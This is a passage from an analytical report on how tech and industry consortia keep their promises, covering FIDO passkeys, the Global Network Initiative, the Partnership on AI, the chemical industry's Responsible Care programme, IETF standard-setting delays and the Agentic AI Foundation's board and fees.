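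Some companies' announcements credit the protocol for this, but the phones use the format and pass the data between two apps on the same device. Someone replacing an iPhone with an Android phone therefore needs a third company's help. They can copy their passkeys from Apple's manager to Bitwarden on the old phone, let Bitwarden sync them to the new one, and import them into Google's manager if they want to. Shic adds that some passkeys can't move because they contain a counter that websites can use to detect copies.

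The exchange also does little to help people who want to keep their own copy of their keys. In the 1Password forum thread *Does exporting export Passkeys?* (brettn, 2026), an employee explained that the company leaves passkeys out of its export files to avoid exposing the private keys in plain text.

The password manager a customer is leaving can also restrict where their passkeys go. Under Google's instructions for Android developers, the exporting app can check which app will receive the passkeys and refuse the export if it doesn't trust that app. Before the feature's release, Android Authority found a message in Google's code that read "Export blocked for your protection", to be shown when the other manager "doesn't follow best practices". Some check is sensible because a fake password manager could otherwise collect all of a person's passkeys. But the company losing the customer shouldn't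 be the only judge of its rival's practices.

### Who sits on the board

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Leadership* lists 45 companies on its board in December 2026. A Google manager was president and an Apple manager was vice president. At least nine of the 45 were banks or payment companies, and three sold password managers. Three of the original founders (Infineon, Lenovo and PayPal) still had seats. OpenAI had joined that year as the alliance began working on logins for AI agents.

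A company can apply for a board seat after at least six months' active work as a sponsor, the tier below. Sponsors can vote in the working groups that write specifications, while government agencies can take part but not vote. Associates, the lowest tier, pay less than sponsors and board members. Associates with up to 100 employees paid $3,250 a year in 2026, up from $2,750 in 2023, and larger ones paid $18,000, up from $16,500.

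Under the 2015 agreement, only the board could approve a specification, and a Proposed Standard needed the votes of two-thirds of all eligible board members. Votes by the wider membership were advisory. A company and its subsidiaries counted as one member.

Mozilla, Red Hat and Bitwarden are sponsors and so have no vote on the board. The FIDO Alliance lists neither KeePassXC nor any consumer or digital-rights group among its members. Every board member works for a company that issues passkeys, accepts them, or sells related products or services. This may explain why the security of exported keys had powerful advocates inside the alliance, while calls to let users keep their own copies of their passkeys came mainly from outside.

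Apple and Google have only two of the board's 45 votes, so its composition is weak evidence of capture. Their power comes mainly from their control of phones, because most people could not have moved their passkeys until those two companies built the feature, whatever specifications the alliance approved.

### How the promises have held up

The FIDO Alliance's founders promised an option to replace passwords, and the alliance has delivered one that is much harder to steal. It has also kept its promise of open specifications. KeePassXC's volunteers added passkeys without joining the alliance or asking its permission, which is stronger evidence of openness than adoption by member companies.

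The promise that users could choose any compliant device is weaker in practice because the standard lets sites refuse some of them. Nobody promised in 2013 that people could move their keys, since the design then kept each key in its device. In 2022 the largest members began copying keys between devices, but only within their own systems. The Alliance's stated mission was "interoperable" login, so it should have had a way to move keys between companies' systems ready by then.

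Instead, Apple's customers waited three years and Google's about three and a half. Part of the delay was technical. Passkeys had no common format, and a careless transfer system would have helped thieves steal them. But the smaller managers had a prototype within months, and Apple had repaired its login button quickly in 2019, when the change made its product easier to adopt, whereas portable passkeys made it easier to leave. The companies haven't said how much that mattered to them, and the alliance couldn't have made them move faster, because its contract didn't require members to build anything. By the time Google shipped transfers, hundreds of millions of people had created passkeys, many of them in managers they couldn't easily leave.

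## The Global Network Initiative and the Partnership on AI

The founders of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) and the Partnership on AI, unlike those of the FIDO Alliance, gave campaigners and academics seats on the board and wrote the public's interests into their founding documents. Selznick's question about co-optation therefore applies to both organizations, namely whether the outsiders got real power or only a share of the responsibility.

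### A promise about governments

In 2006, trust between internet companies and human rights groups was very low. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities data about the journalist Shi Tao that led to his conviction, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. Companies, campaigners, academics and investors negotiated for two years and launched the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in October 2008, according to a GNI fact sheet (2024).

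Companies that join the Global Network Initiative promise to protect their users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or censorship. They must still obey local law, but where it falls short of international standards, they should "avoid, minimize, or otherwise address the adverse impact", according to the initiative's *Assessment FAQ*.

If the police in an authoritarian country ask a phone company for the call records of everyone near a protest, a GNI member should ask for the demand in writing, check its legal basis, interpret it as narrowly as it can and tell the customers if the law allows. The company may challenge the demand in court, but it can weigh the cost and the chance of winning first. If the demand is legal and the police insist, the company can probably hand over the records without breaking its GNI commitments.

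### Thirteen votes

The Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter*, last revised in April 2024, gives companies up to six seats on the board. Campaign groups and other nonprofits have three, academics two and investors one, and an independent chair also votes. Each group chooses its own directors. Companies pay annual dues, and the other members pay a nominal amount. GNI also seeks grants from foundations and governments.

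The board can expel a member for reasons that include failing its assessment, not paying its dues and disclosing confidential information. Expulsion takes two-thirds of the whole board, or nine votes, including at least half of each group. Four of the six company directors can therefore block another company's expulsion. But the board needs the same majority to find that a company has passed its assessment, so two of the three nonprofit directors, or the single investor, could block that finding. On paper, this gives outsiders far more power than EFF had with its one vote among hundreds at W3C.

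### EFF leaves

EFF helped negotiate GNI's creation but resigned on 10 October 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden began disclosing the extent of US National Security Agency surveillance. Four years later, EFF also left W3C, over copy protection.

In its resignation letter, EFF (2013) explained that companies could not talk about the secret orders they had received, so it would no longer sign joint statements that relied on what companies told it about the security of their products. It also doubted that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover weaknesses that governments had secretly forced on companies. EFF credited GNI with helping to make companies more aware of censorship and surveillance, and noted that many companies now published reports on government demands. It did not accuse the companies of bad faith.

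GNI responded to the disclosures by lobbying. Within six weeks of EFF's departure, it joined a call for Congress to reform surveillance (Global Network Initiative, *Civil Society Groups and Tech Companies Call for Surveillance Reform*, 2013). In 2014 the US government began letting companies publish, in broad ranges, the number of secret orders they received.

The obstacle EFF described remains. *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023), the Global Network Initiative's report on the 2021/22 assessments, still gives American national security orders as an example of what companies may be legally barred from showing an assessor. The assessors of all 11 companies nevertheless told the board that they had seen enough, which may be true of the companies' procedures but can't be true of orders the assessors were not allowed to see.

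### How an assessment works

GNI has its member companies assessed every two to three years. Each company picks and pays an assessor from a list that GNI has approved, which has included law firms and a branch of Deloitte. For the next 12 months the assessor may not take a job with the company or advise it on GNI matters.

The assessor spends up to six months reading internal documents and interviewing staff, first to establish which procedures the company has, then to see how it used them in about eight real cases. Nonprofits, academics and investors can suggest cases, and 68 of the 88 cases in the 2021/22 round were chosen in response to their suggestions. The company and the assessor make the final choice, but the report must explain why they left out any suggested case. The company may draft parts of the report, but the assessor must verify the facts.

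The board then reads the confidential report, questions the assessor and the company separately, and votes after the company's representatives leave the room. To pass, a company must have made "good-faith efforts" to follow the principles and be improving. In 2021/22 all 11 companies passed: BT, Ericsson, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nokia, Orange, Telenor, Telia, Vodafone and Yahoo.

A pass means less than it may seem to. GNI does not judge how a company handled any individual case, and it warns readers not to generalise from eight cases to the thousands of demands a company may receive. Not judging individual cases is sensible, since a part-time board couldn't rule on every demand, and confidentiality probably makes companies more candid. But the public gets only a one-line verdict, and every company in that round passed.

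Some members thought GNI had given up too much. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, whose leaders had taken part in the founding negotiations, resigned in February 2016 over the terms on which GNI was admitting seven telecoms companies. In *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), the center complained that over the previous year the board had retreated from checking whether companies complied with the standards, and noted that GNI's annual budget was well under $1 million. Human Rights in China (HRIC), a founding member, left that July. HRIC (2016) praised GNI's work on policy and said only that it would put its resources into other ways of dealing with the problem.

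### What companies changed

Assessors made 66 recommendations in the 2021/22 round. Companies may reject them, but must explain why at the next assessment. The outsiders on the board can therefore ask about specific recommendations two or three years later.

There are signs that GNI's assessments work. After the previous round, Google gave its human rights programme a formal structure and a global head, and started an internal conference because assessors had asked for more communication with staff. Orange added more detail to its public report on government demands, partly on an assessor's advice. Vodafone introduced new checks on whether its national companies were following its policy on police requests. The evidence comes from GNI, which has an interest in showing results, and Orange was also adapting to a French law on human rights risks. Still, these are specific changes that followed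 specific advice. Nearly all of them involve staffing, training and reporting, so it is hard to tell whether they made any user's data safer.

Ranking Digital Rights, a research group that scores companies on their policies, offers a rough outside check. Ndiwalana's *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands* reports the group's 2026 findings on 12 telecoms companies. Only MTN, Telefónica and Telenor, all current or former GNI members, disclosed how many orders to shut down networks they had received. However, the five companies that committed to push back against excessive demands included América Móvil, which has not appeared in GNI's assessments, but not Orange, which is still a member. Companies that already valued openness may also have been more likely to join GNI, so the pattern is only weak evidence that GNI's assessments work.

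### Telenor in Myanmar

The hardest test of GNI's method was the case of Telenor, a phone company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, which passed GNI's assessment. Telenor had run a network in Myanmar since 2014. After the army seized power on 1 February 2021, Telenor's subsidiary gave the junta sensitive data about its customers, including hundreds of opponents and others at risk of arrest, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Fakta om Telenors virksomhet i Myanmar*. Telenor sold the business in March 2022.

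GNI's assessment covered the period up to 1 October 2021, which included the first eight months after the coup. The board found that Telenor was making good-faith efforts. The published summary praised its work with other organisations and recommended more discussion of how to leave conflict zones responsibly. It did not mention that the company had given customers' data to the junta.

Ndiwalana writes that Telenor first admitted in 2026, in response to legal action, that it had complied with the junta's demands. In September 2026 Norwegian police charged the company with complicity in crimes against humanity, a step short of an indictment. B.T.'s *Domstol åbner for søgsmål mod Telenor i sag om data til militærstyre* (2026) reported that a Norwegian court agreed days later to hear a class action on behalf of at least 1,253 people. Telenor denies that it owes compensation and says its employees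 risked prison, torture or death if they refused the army's orders.

That is a serious defence. GNI's principles don't require anyone to die to protect a customer's call records. The board may also have known much more than it published. But if it did, its nonprofit directors could not have warned the people affected, because GNI forbids members to reveal its confidential discussions and can expel those who do. Campaigners who join the board may therefore learn things they cannot disclose. A similar difficulty made EFF leave, though that one involved government secrecy, whereas here the obstacle would have been a company's confidentiality.

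### Who belongs now

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) had 39 members in December 2013, seven of them companies, according to MSI Integrity, and more than 100 by 2024. Fifteen companies were due for assessment in the round that began in 2024, including Cloudflare, Zoom and Wikimedia but not Apple or Amazon. Nonprofits are still joining, including WITNESS, which helps people document abuses on video and became a member in June 2026, according to GNI's *GNI Welcomes New Members* (2026).

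Telecoms companies have been leaving the Global Network Initiative. Media Rights Agenda reported that Telefónica and Millicom took part in the 2018/19 assessment round, but neither took part in the next one. By 2026 MTN and Vodafone were no longer active members either. A company that does not want to be assessed can leave, and the rules then no longer apply to it.

The most surprising new member is AppLogic Networks, formerly Sandvine. The US government put Sandvine on a trade blacklist in 2024 because Egypt used its equipment for censorship and surveillance, and removed it later that year after the company promised reforms. In *GNI Welcomes New Observer Member* (2025), the Global Network Initiative announced that it had admitted the company as an observer, noting its new owners and its commitment to focus on democracies. A year later it became a full member. Observers don't undergo independent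 assessment, and new members start by assessing themselves, so GNI admitted the company before any independent assessor had tested its promises under GNI's procedure.

The public also waits a long time for results. GNI's latest published assessments cover conduct up to October 2021. The next round was due to run until 2026, but GNI's *Accountability* news page listed no public report from it in July 2026.

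### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016, together with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Apple joined them in January 2017. In their founding tenets they promised to try to ensure that AI benefited as many people as possible, and to oppose uses of AI that would violate human rights. They intended the partnership to carry out research, hold discussions and recommend good practice, but not to lobby governments.

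The Partnership on AI's board was to have equal numbers of company and outside directors. The first outside directors included Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union's Massachusetts branch and Deirdre Mulligan, who had studied the Do Not Track talks. Another was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic but was then at OpenAI, a nonprofit at the time. So one of the seats meant to balance the companies went to OpenAI, which soon became one of their main competitors. Companies and charitable foundations fund the Partnership.

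Unlike GNI, the partnership had no assessors. A company could endorse the tenets without anyone checking whether it followed them.

Two members left the Partnership on AI in 2020. In June, WIRED reported the departure of Baidu, which had joined in 2018 and was the only Chinese company in the partnership. The stated reason was the cost of membership, though relations between the US and China were also deteriorating at the time. In October, the international digital rights group Access Now resigned because it had seen no sign that the partnership was changing companies' attitudes or getting them to consult civil society regularly. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, and the partnership had not endorsed one.

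Events that summer supported Access Now's complaint. In June 2020, amid mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its own system for a year. Neither company needed the partnership to prompt its decision.

Its work is the main evidence of whether the Partnership on AI has kept its founding commitments. In 2019 it published a critical report on software that courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2020 it helped launch a public database of harm caused by AI, and it has since issued guidance on publishing risky research, on AI-generated media and on releasing large AI models.

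The Partnership on AI's best evidence of a changed practice concerns the people who label data for AI systems, often for low pay. The partnership published guidance on hiring them in 2021. DeepMind adopted it, and in 2022 the two described the results in a joint case study. One of DeepMind's new rules was that workers should earn at least a living wage for where they lived. DeepMind had volunteered and helped write the case study, but the rule was specific and financially benefited workers who had no say in the decision.

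### Assessment and discussion

GNI's assessments have produced a more regular record of company conduct than the partnership's discussions have. GNI assesses companies repeatedly, so a company that ignored earlier advice has to explain why to a board that remembers it. The partnership has a similar record mainly where companies agreed to write one. Companies that endorsed its 2023 guidance on AI-generated media, including OpenAI and TikTok, agreed to publish accounts of how they applied it.

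The Global Network Initiative has not necessarily changed its members more by assessing them, though. A living wage for data workers is a more tangible gain than a new human rights committee, and it came from the Partnership on AI, which has no assessors. DeepMind could also pay its workers more without defying anyone, whereas a phone company that protects its customers may have to refuse an army's demands. An assessment shows whether a company has a procedure for such demands, but Telenor's customers had to go to court to find out what the company had actually done.

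## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The Partnership on AI promised to benefit as many people as possible, which is too broad for anyone to check. CNCF's rule that it owns the name of every project it accepts was narrow enough to help it keep NATS. Most promises fall between these two in breadth. The table lists fourteen promises, including two that campaigners wanted from W3C's members but never got.

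| Body and promise | Who could enforce it | What it cost members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C: free patent licences | W3C, and users in court | Possible royalties | Kept |
| W3C: limits on tracking | Nobody | Advertising revenue | Never made |
| W3C: no lawsuits for breaking copy protection | Users in court, had members agreed | A legal weapon | Never made |
| Linux Foundation: support for Linux and Torvalds | Paying members, through the board | About 3% of spending on the kernel in 2025 | Kept |
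| Linux Foundation: two directors elected by individuals | Nobody outside the board, which could amend the bylaws | Two seats of 16 | Dropped |
| CNCF: the foundation owns each project's name | The Linux Foundation | The donor's control of its brand | Kept, after a dispute |
| Open Handset Alliance: open-source Android code | Anyone with a copy | Little, since Google kept the app store | Kept |
| Open Handset Alliance: freedom to customise Android | Competition authorities | Some of Google's hold on search | Narrowed |
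| OpenID Foundation: free specifications | Users in court | Little | Kept |
| OpenID Foundation: user-centric identity | Nobody | Providers' hold on customers | Narrowed |
| FIDO Alliance: open specifications | The alliance and its members | Little | Kept |
| FIDO Alliance: free choice of device | Nobody | Websites' control over logins | Narrowed |
| Global Network Initiative: resisting excessive government demands | Its board | Conflict with governments | Unclear |
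| Partnership on AI: benefit to as many people as possible | Nobody | Varied | Too vague to judge |

Six of the fourteen commitments have held. Some of the other eight results are debatable. For example, the OpenID Foundation has also kept its "user-centric" promise if one reads the term as loosely as the foundation's chairman did in 2012.

### Promises in legal form

Of the six promises that held, five concern patents, code or names. This suggests that a promise lasts longer when it is written into a licence or a trademark transfer, which a court can enforce, than when it appears in a statement of purpose.

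*Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Sharma, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar view from a workshop of 24 researchers and practitioners, who thought that a community's ability to make important decisions depends on who owns the intellectual property. But a licence protects only the versions the owner has already released. Redis's creator promised in 2018 to keep its licence, and the company dropped it for new versions in 2024.

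The Linux Foundation's support for Linux fits this explanation worst. The foundation still provides the support it promised in a launch announcement, although the announcement gave Linux users nothing to enforce. Keeping the promise also costs little because the kernel takes a small share of the budget, and many of the largest members run their businesses on Linux.

The binding promises might have lasted without any licence, because companies have lawyers read contracts before signing them and tend to bind themselves only to what they don't mind giving away. The NATS dispute is the best evidence that legal form matters in itself, because Synadia wanted the name enough to hire lawyers and still had to give it up. But this is one case, and no court ruled on the contract.

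### Members' revenue

Companies' unwillingness to give up advantages explains several of the failures more directly. Advertisers would not stop collecting browsing histories, and most of W3C's members refused to give up the ability to sue people who broke copy protection. Apple and Google took years to let customers move their passkeys to a rival's manager.

W3C's patent policy is hard to reconcile with the other cases. It took possible royalties away from some members, yet W3C went from a draft that allowed fees to a final royalty-free policy in 21 months, with wide support.

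Many W3C members could expect to benefit from a web without patent fees, and they could still exclude a valuable patent from the policy. The advertising networks had neither advantage, since profiling was central to their business and W3C had nothing to offer them in return. So a rule that costs some members money can pass if those members get something back or can protect what they value most.

Passkeys suggest that members' commercial interests may delay a rule without defeating it, since Apple and Google did eventually allow transfers.

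### Engineers and products

Consortia can approve standards, but they depend on others to build them, which can leave the builders in control. Google shipped its Topics advertising system in Chrome after W3C's architecture group had asked it not to proceed. Meta's employees kept the final say over changes to PyTorch's code for nearly two years after Meta gave the project away. Android is the extreme case, because Google wrote the system, owned the app store and never gave its partners a vote.

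NATS is the worst fit. Synadia had paid for nearly all the work on the server but failed to take the project with it. It still maintains NATS, so it probably has the most influence over what the software does. Employing the engineers gives a company control over daily work, but the trademark owner controls the name and therefore who can sell a product as NATS.

Written rules are a poor guide to which company has power. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared the first and latest versions of the governance file in 637 software projects. Over time the files named more roles and duties, and the projects gave more attention to how they dealt with outside groups. These changes don't show that founders gave anything up, because a project can define ten committee roles and fill them all with one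 company's staff.

### Law and exit

Laws from outside the consortia made the clearest difference in web privacy, where California required sites to honor a signal much like the one they had ignored. Regulators also gave legal force to login standards in British and Brazilian banking.

The European Android case fits this explanation worst. The Commission's 2018 decision led Google to lift its ban on incompatible versions of Android in Europe, but companies still had no app store that could replace Google's, and Google still controls Android.

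Governments can also work against a promise, as Myanmar's army did when it demanded data about Telenor's customers.

Leaving a body changes the outcome only if the member takes something the others need. Browser makers left W3C's HTML work in 2004 and ended up in control of the standard because they made the browsers. EFF resigned from W3C and the Global Network Initiative, and neither body changed its decision.

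Participants at the workshop described by Sharma and colleagues thought that forks do harm by dividing the community, that purely technical disagreements rarely cause a permanent split, and that some forks later reunite with the original. In 2014, programmers unhappy with one company's control of Node.js, a tool for running web software, forked it as io.js. The two versions merged the next year under a new foundation. The programmers got the change they wanted because the company could not easily replace them.

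### Evidence from the chemical industry

The table includes too few consortia to separate the effects of cost, legal form and the law. Studies of industry self-regulation use much larger samples. The most thoroughly studied programme is the chemical industry's, and its codes are more like the Global Network Initiative's principles than a technical standard.

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. Five years later the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The code on pollution required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much to reduce. Companies assessed their own progress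 every year.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

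Large and well-known firms were more likely to belong, and so were firms that polluted more than their peers. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as insurance. After an accident, a company could point to the programme as evidence that it had followed accepted practice, and outsiders could not easily tell careful members from careless ones.

Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This finding weakened when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, a method that relies entirely on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were more confident that the programme had not made its members improve faster. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and both members and non-members became cleaner.

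Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion with more years of data. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to account for the fact that dirtier firms tended to join the programme. They estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants that did not join. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the gap equals roughly four years of reductions.

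Members did better on accidents. Estimates for the same years suggest that the programme prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. The contrast makes sense because an explosion wrecks the company's own factory, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. The contrast also supports the revenue explanation, since members made more effort where it saved them money.

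### Expulsion and outside checks

For its first decade, Responsible Care had no serious penalty. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* reports that the American Chemistry Council said it had never expelled a member, although some had reportedly resigned under pressure. The chemical distributors' association was stricter. In 1995 it ended the membership of three companies for refusing to take part in an outside check of their policies, and it removed nine more after it introduced on-site audits.

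*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises Lenox and Nash's comparison of four trade associations' programmes, which covered more than 4,000 firms in the chemical, textile and paper industries. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms tended to join another. Only the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members.

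Lenox and Nash only speculate that expulsion was the reason, and four programmes are too few to show whether it was. The distributors also had a commercial motive for strictness. Nash explains that chemical manufacturers were already auditing them and could stop doing business with those that failed, so one recognised audit saved the distributors trouble. A company that lost its membership could therefore lose business as well as its place in the association.

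This helps explain why the power to expel members has been less useful to the Global Network Initiative. Several telecoms companies have left it, apparently without losing customers.

Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory from 2005, which let researchers test whether outside checks improve results. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, also found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

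These results are hard to reconcile with King's later account. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. He named impartial checks as a feature of successful programmes, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Certification alone doesn't provide that pressure or threat.

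What auditors check may matter more than whether they are independent. According to Nash, the voluntary checks that came before certification established whether a company had a documented plan for, say, a chemical spill on the road, but not whether the plan worked. Assessments by the Global Network Initiative have a similar limit.

The programme has also lost some of its outside scrutiny. *Environmental Ethics*, written by a man who sat on the chemical association's Public Advisory Panel for seven years, reports that the panel ended in 2000 and its successor in 2006. This is one participant's account, and he thought self-regulation had brought partial benefits.

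The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that sulphur oxide emissions have fallen 45% since 2017, while emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen 2%. It adds that more facilities now report hazardous air pollutants. Without figures for companies outside Responsible Care, nobody can tell how much of either change the programme caused.

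### Commercial interests and delay

The chemical studies concern conduct, which a company can promise to improve and then neglect. Technical standards are different, because a company that ignores a widely used standard makes products that don't work with anyone else's. Reaching agreement on a standard is the harder part, but once members agree, they have their own reasons to follow it. This probably helps explain why promises of free specifications have held up better than promises about behaviour.

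*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) measured how much commercial interests slow standard setting at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body that writes many of the internet's basic standards. Its early members were mainly academics and government researchers, but companies sent many more people as the internet became a business during the 1990s.

Anyone could submit a draft to one of the body's working groups, but it became a standard only with rough consensus, meaning broad agreement well short of unanimity. Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003. For each draft, he calculated the share of organisations on the group's mailing list with commercial internet addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

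Commercially important standards may also be technically harder, so Simcoe used informational and experimental papers as a control. The same groups publish these papers through the same process, but the standards body doesn't endorse them, so companies have less reason to fight over them. If commercial participation slowed standards more than it slowed these papers, the likely cause was a conflict over who would gain.

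He found that each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points, which implies about eight months of delay, a substantial part of the 774 days that standards took on average. Proposals from academics and nonprofit bodies took three to six months longer than others, perhaps because these groups were less able or willing to make concessions.

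Simcoe's theory also explains why W3C could agree on patents but not on tracking. In his model, members hold out for their preferred design when it would bring them private gains and the winners can't easily compensate the losers. Companies can trade technical features or promise generous patent licences, but they have few ways to compensate a rival for giving up a line of business. Some delay is useful, because proposals improve while members argue.

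The estimate depends on authors not moving contested drafts into the less contested category. Simcoe tested for this by inferring authors' intentions from the wording of their first drafts. The result concerns speed, so it doesn't show whether companies got worse standards adopted or broke any promise. Still, it is better evidence than a single famous deadlock because it covers ordinary drafts that never made the news.

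### Disputes, silence and missing comparisons

Most of the promises in the table are well documented because people fought over them. EFF's campaign produced years of published argument about copy protection, and the NATS dispute produced a public file of letters and agreements. A foundation that receives a trademark on time and renews it every ten years leaves researchers almost nothing to find. Most of the companies that gave CNCF its other projects may have kept every promise they made.

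Simcoe noted in 2010 that one list of standards organisations had more than 400 entries. Researchers have studied only a few in detail, and those tend to be famous, rich or controversial. The evidence can also be biased in the opposite direction, because a consortium that fails in its second year may leave only a dead website, while the Linux Foundation publishes an annual report.

The chemical studies also have this problem. Nash counted only about seven American trade associations with environmental codes, out of thousands, and most of the seven represented industries that the public distrusted. Results from Responsible Care may therefore be a poor guide to industries that cooperate without an earlier scandal. Noori and colleagues didn't choose projects because of their disputes, but they could study only projects with written rules.

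No one can observe what would have happened without a consortium. King and Lenox could at least compare members with non-members, but the comparison is imperfect because a programme can also affect companies outside it. Non-members began improving faster after Responsible Care started, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' attention to them. If so, the comparison makes the programme's effect on members look worse than it was and leaves out a benefit to the public.

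W3C has no such comparison group, because every major browser maker belongs to it and no other web has developed without it. Nobody can therefore establish whether companies would have finished the copy-protection standard elsewhere, and whether W3C's involvement helped users depends largely on that.

The judgement also depends on when it is made. In 2024 a critic could fairly have said that passkeys locked people into their phone maker's system, but most of that complaint was out of date by the end of 2026. The Linux Foundation's record on individual members would have looked excellent for its first eight years.

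## The Agentic AI Foundation and other bodies for AI agents

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) was almost a year old in early December 2026. Its promises have had little time to conflict with its members' interests, so the records of older consortia are better evidence of how it will behave than its own. Its launch statements, prices and directors are public, and they show what it promised and who makes its decisions.

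### What agents are and why they need protocols

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and uses other software to do it. If Ana asks a chatbot to move her dental appointment, it can only suggest wording for an email. An agent can check her calendar, request a new time through the dentist's booking system, and try another if the dentist is busy.

Each of those systems has its own commands. Without a shared protocol, each agent's maker would have to write a connector for every service, so ten agents and fifty services would need 500 connectors. With a shared protocol, each agent and each service implements it once, for a total of 60 implementations.

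The best-known agent protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released in November 2024. A service that supports MCP runs a program called an MCP server. When an agent connects, the server sends a list of the actions it offers, called tools, with a plain-language description of what each does and what information it needs. The model picks a tool, the agent's software sends the request, and the server carries it out and returns the result. The model then chooses its next step. According to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2025), by December 2025 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 97 million times a month, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it.

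Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google created, lets agents on different platforms exchange information and tasks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* page. OpenAI's AGENTS.md is only a format for a text file that programmers keep beside their code to tell coding agents how to build and test it.

### The promises of December 2025

The Linux Foundation announced AAIF on 9 December 2025 as a directed fund, the same form as CNCF. Anthropic donated MCP, and OpenAI donated AGENTS.md. Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, donated goose, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer.

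In its launch announcement, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) promised to be "neutral" and "open", to keep the development of agent technology transparent and collaborative, and to encourage wider use of the main open-source AI projects. This statement of purpose mentions neither safety nor the public interest. The rest of the announcement mentions safety only in passing. It describes goose as a way to advance agent technology "safely and consistently", and quotes Nick Cooper of OpenAI, who hoped that shared practices would make agent development "more predictable, interoperable, and safe".

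The co-founders promised more in their own statements that day. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* said AAIF aimed to ensure that agentic AI evolves "in the public interest". OpenAI (2025) used the same phrase, and added that open standards make agents safer and that no single company would control the direction of AGENTS.md.

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) has since adopted the phrase "public interest" and now describes itself as existing "to advance the public interest in agentic AI innovation". This wording is loose and could mean that agents should serve the public, or only that the public gains from innovation. In the description at the foot of its October 2026 press releases, AAIF does not mention the public and promises that agent infrastructure will evolve "openly, neutrally, and at production scale".

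Members' rights depend on the charter of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), whose membership page warns that benefits may change at any time. The board can probably amend the charter, since the Linux Foundation's *Directed Fund Participation Agreement* for a sister fund, the Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance, lets that fund's governing board amend its charter with the Linux Foundation's approval. If AAIF follows the same model, its board could remove a public-interest clause with that approval, and people who use agents would have no say.

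### Eight companies and 305 members

AAIF sells its most powerful membership, Platinum, for $350,000 a year and limits it to eight companies. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took all eight places at launch. Each is entitled to a seat on the governing board. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect someone to a shared seat. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on their number of employees, and no board seat is included for them in the price list. These fees are on top of the dues that members pay separately to the Linux Foundation.

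Nonprofits, universities and government bodies can join for free as Associates if AAIF approves them. They may attend events and propose working groups, but they have no votes or board seats.

In July 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed seven directors from Platinum companies and one, Zhong Wu of Shopify, for the Gold members. Nobody represented Block. According to the foundation, Block's former head of open source, Manik Surtani, had helped found AAIF and was by then on its staff as chief technology officer, which may explain Block's absence. The Gates Foundation took a seat in September. If Wu kept his seat and Block filled its own, the board would have ten directors, eight of them from Platinum companies.

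In the imaginary Latch Alliance, the five founders' share of the seats matched their share of the dues. At AAIF, the eight Platinum companies can fill four-fifths of the board but supply only about a quarter of the dues, even before counting what Silver members pay. AAIF's announcements name at least 42 companies that have joined as Gold members. At list prices, those companies owe $8.4 million a year, and the Platinum companies owe $2.8 million. The comparison is a little unfair to the Platinum companies, because they also donated software and pay many of the engineers who maintain it.

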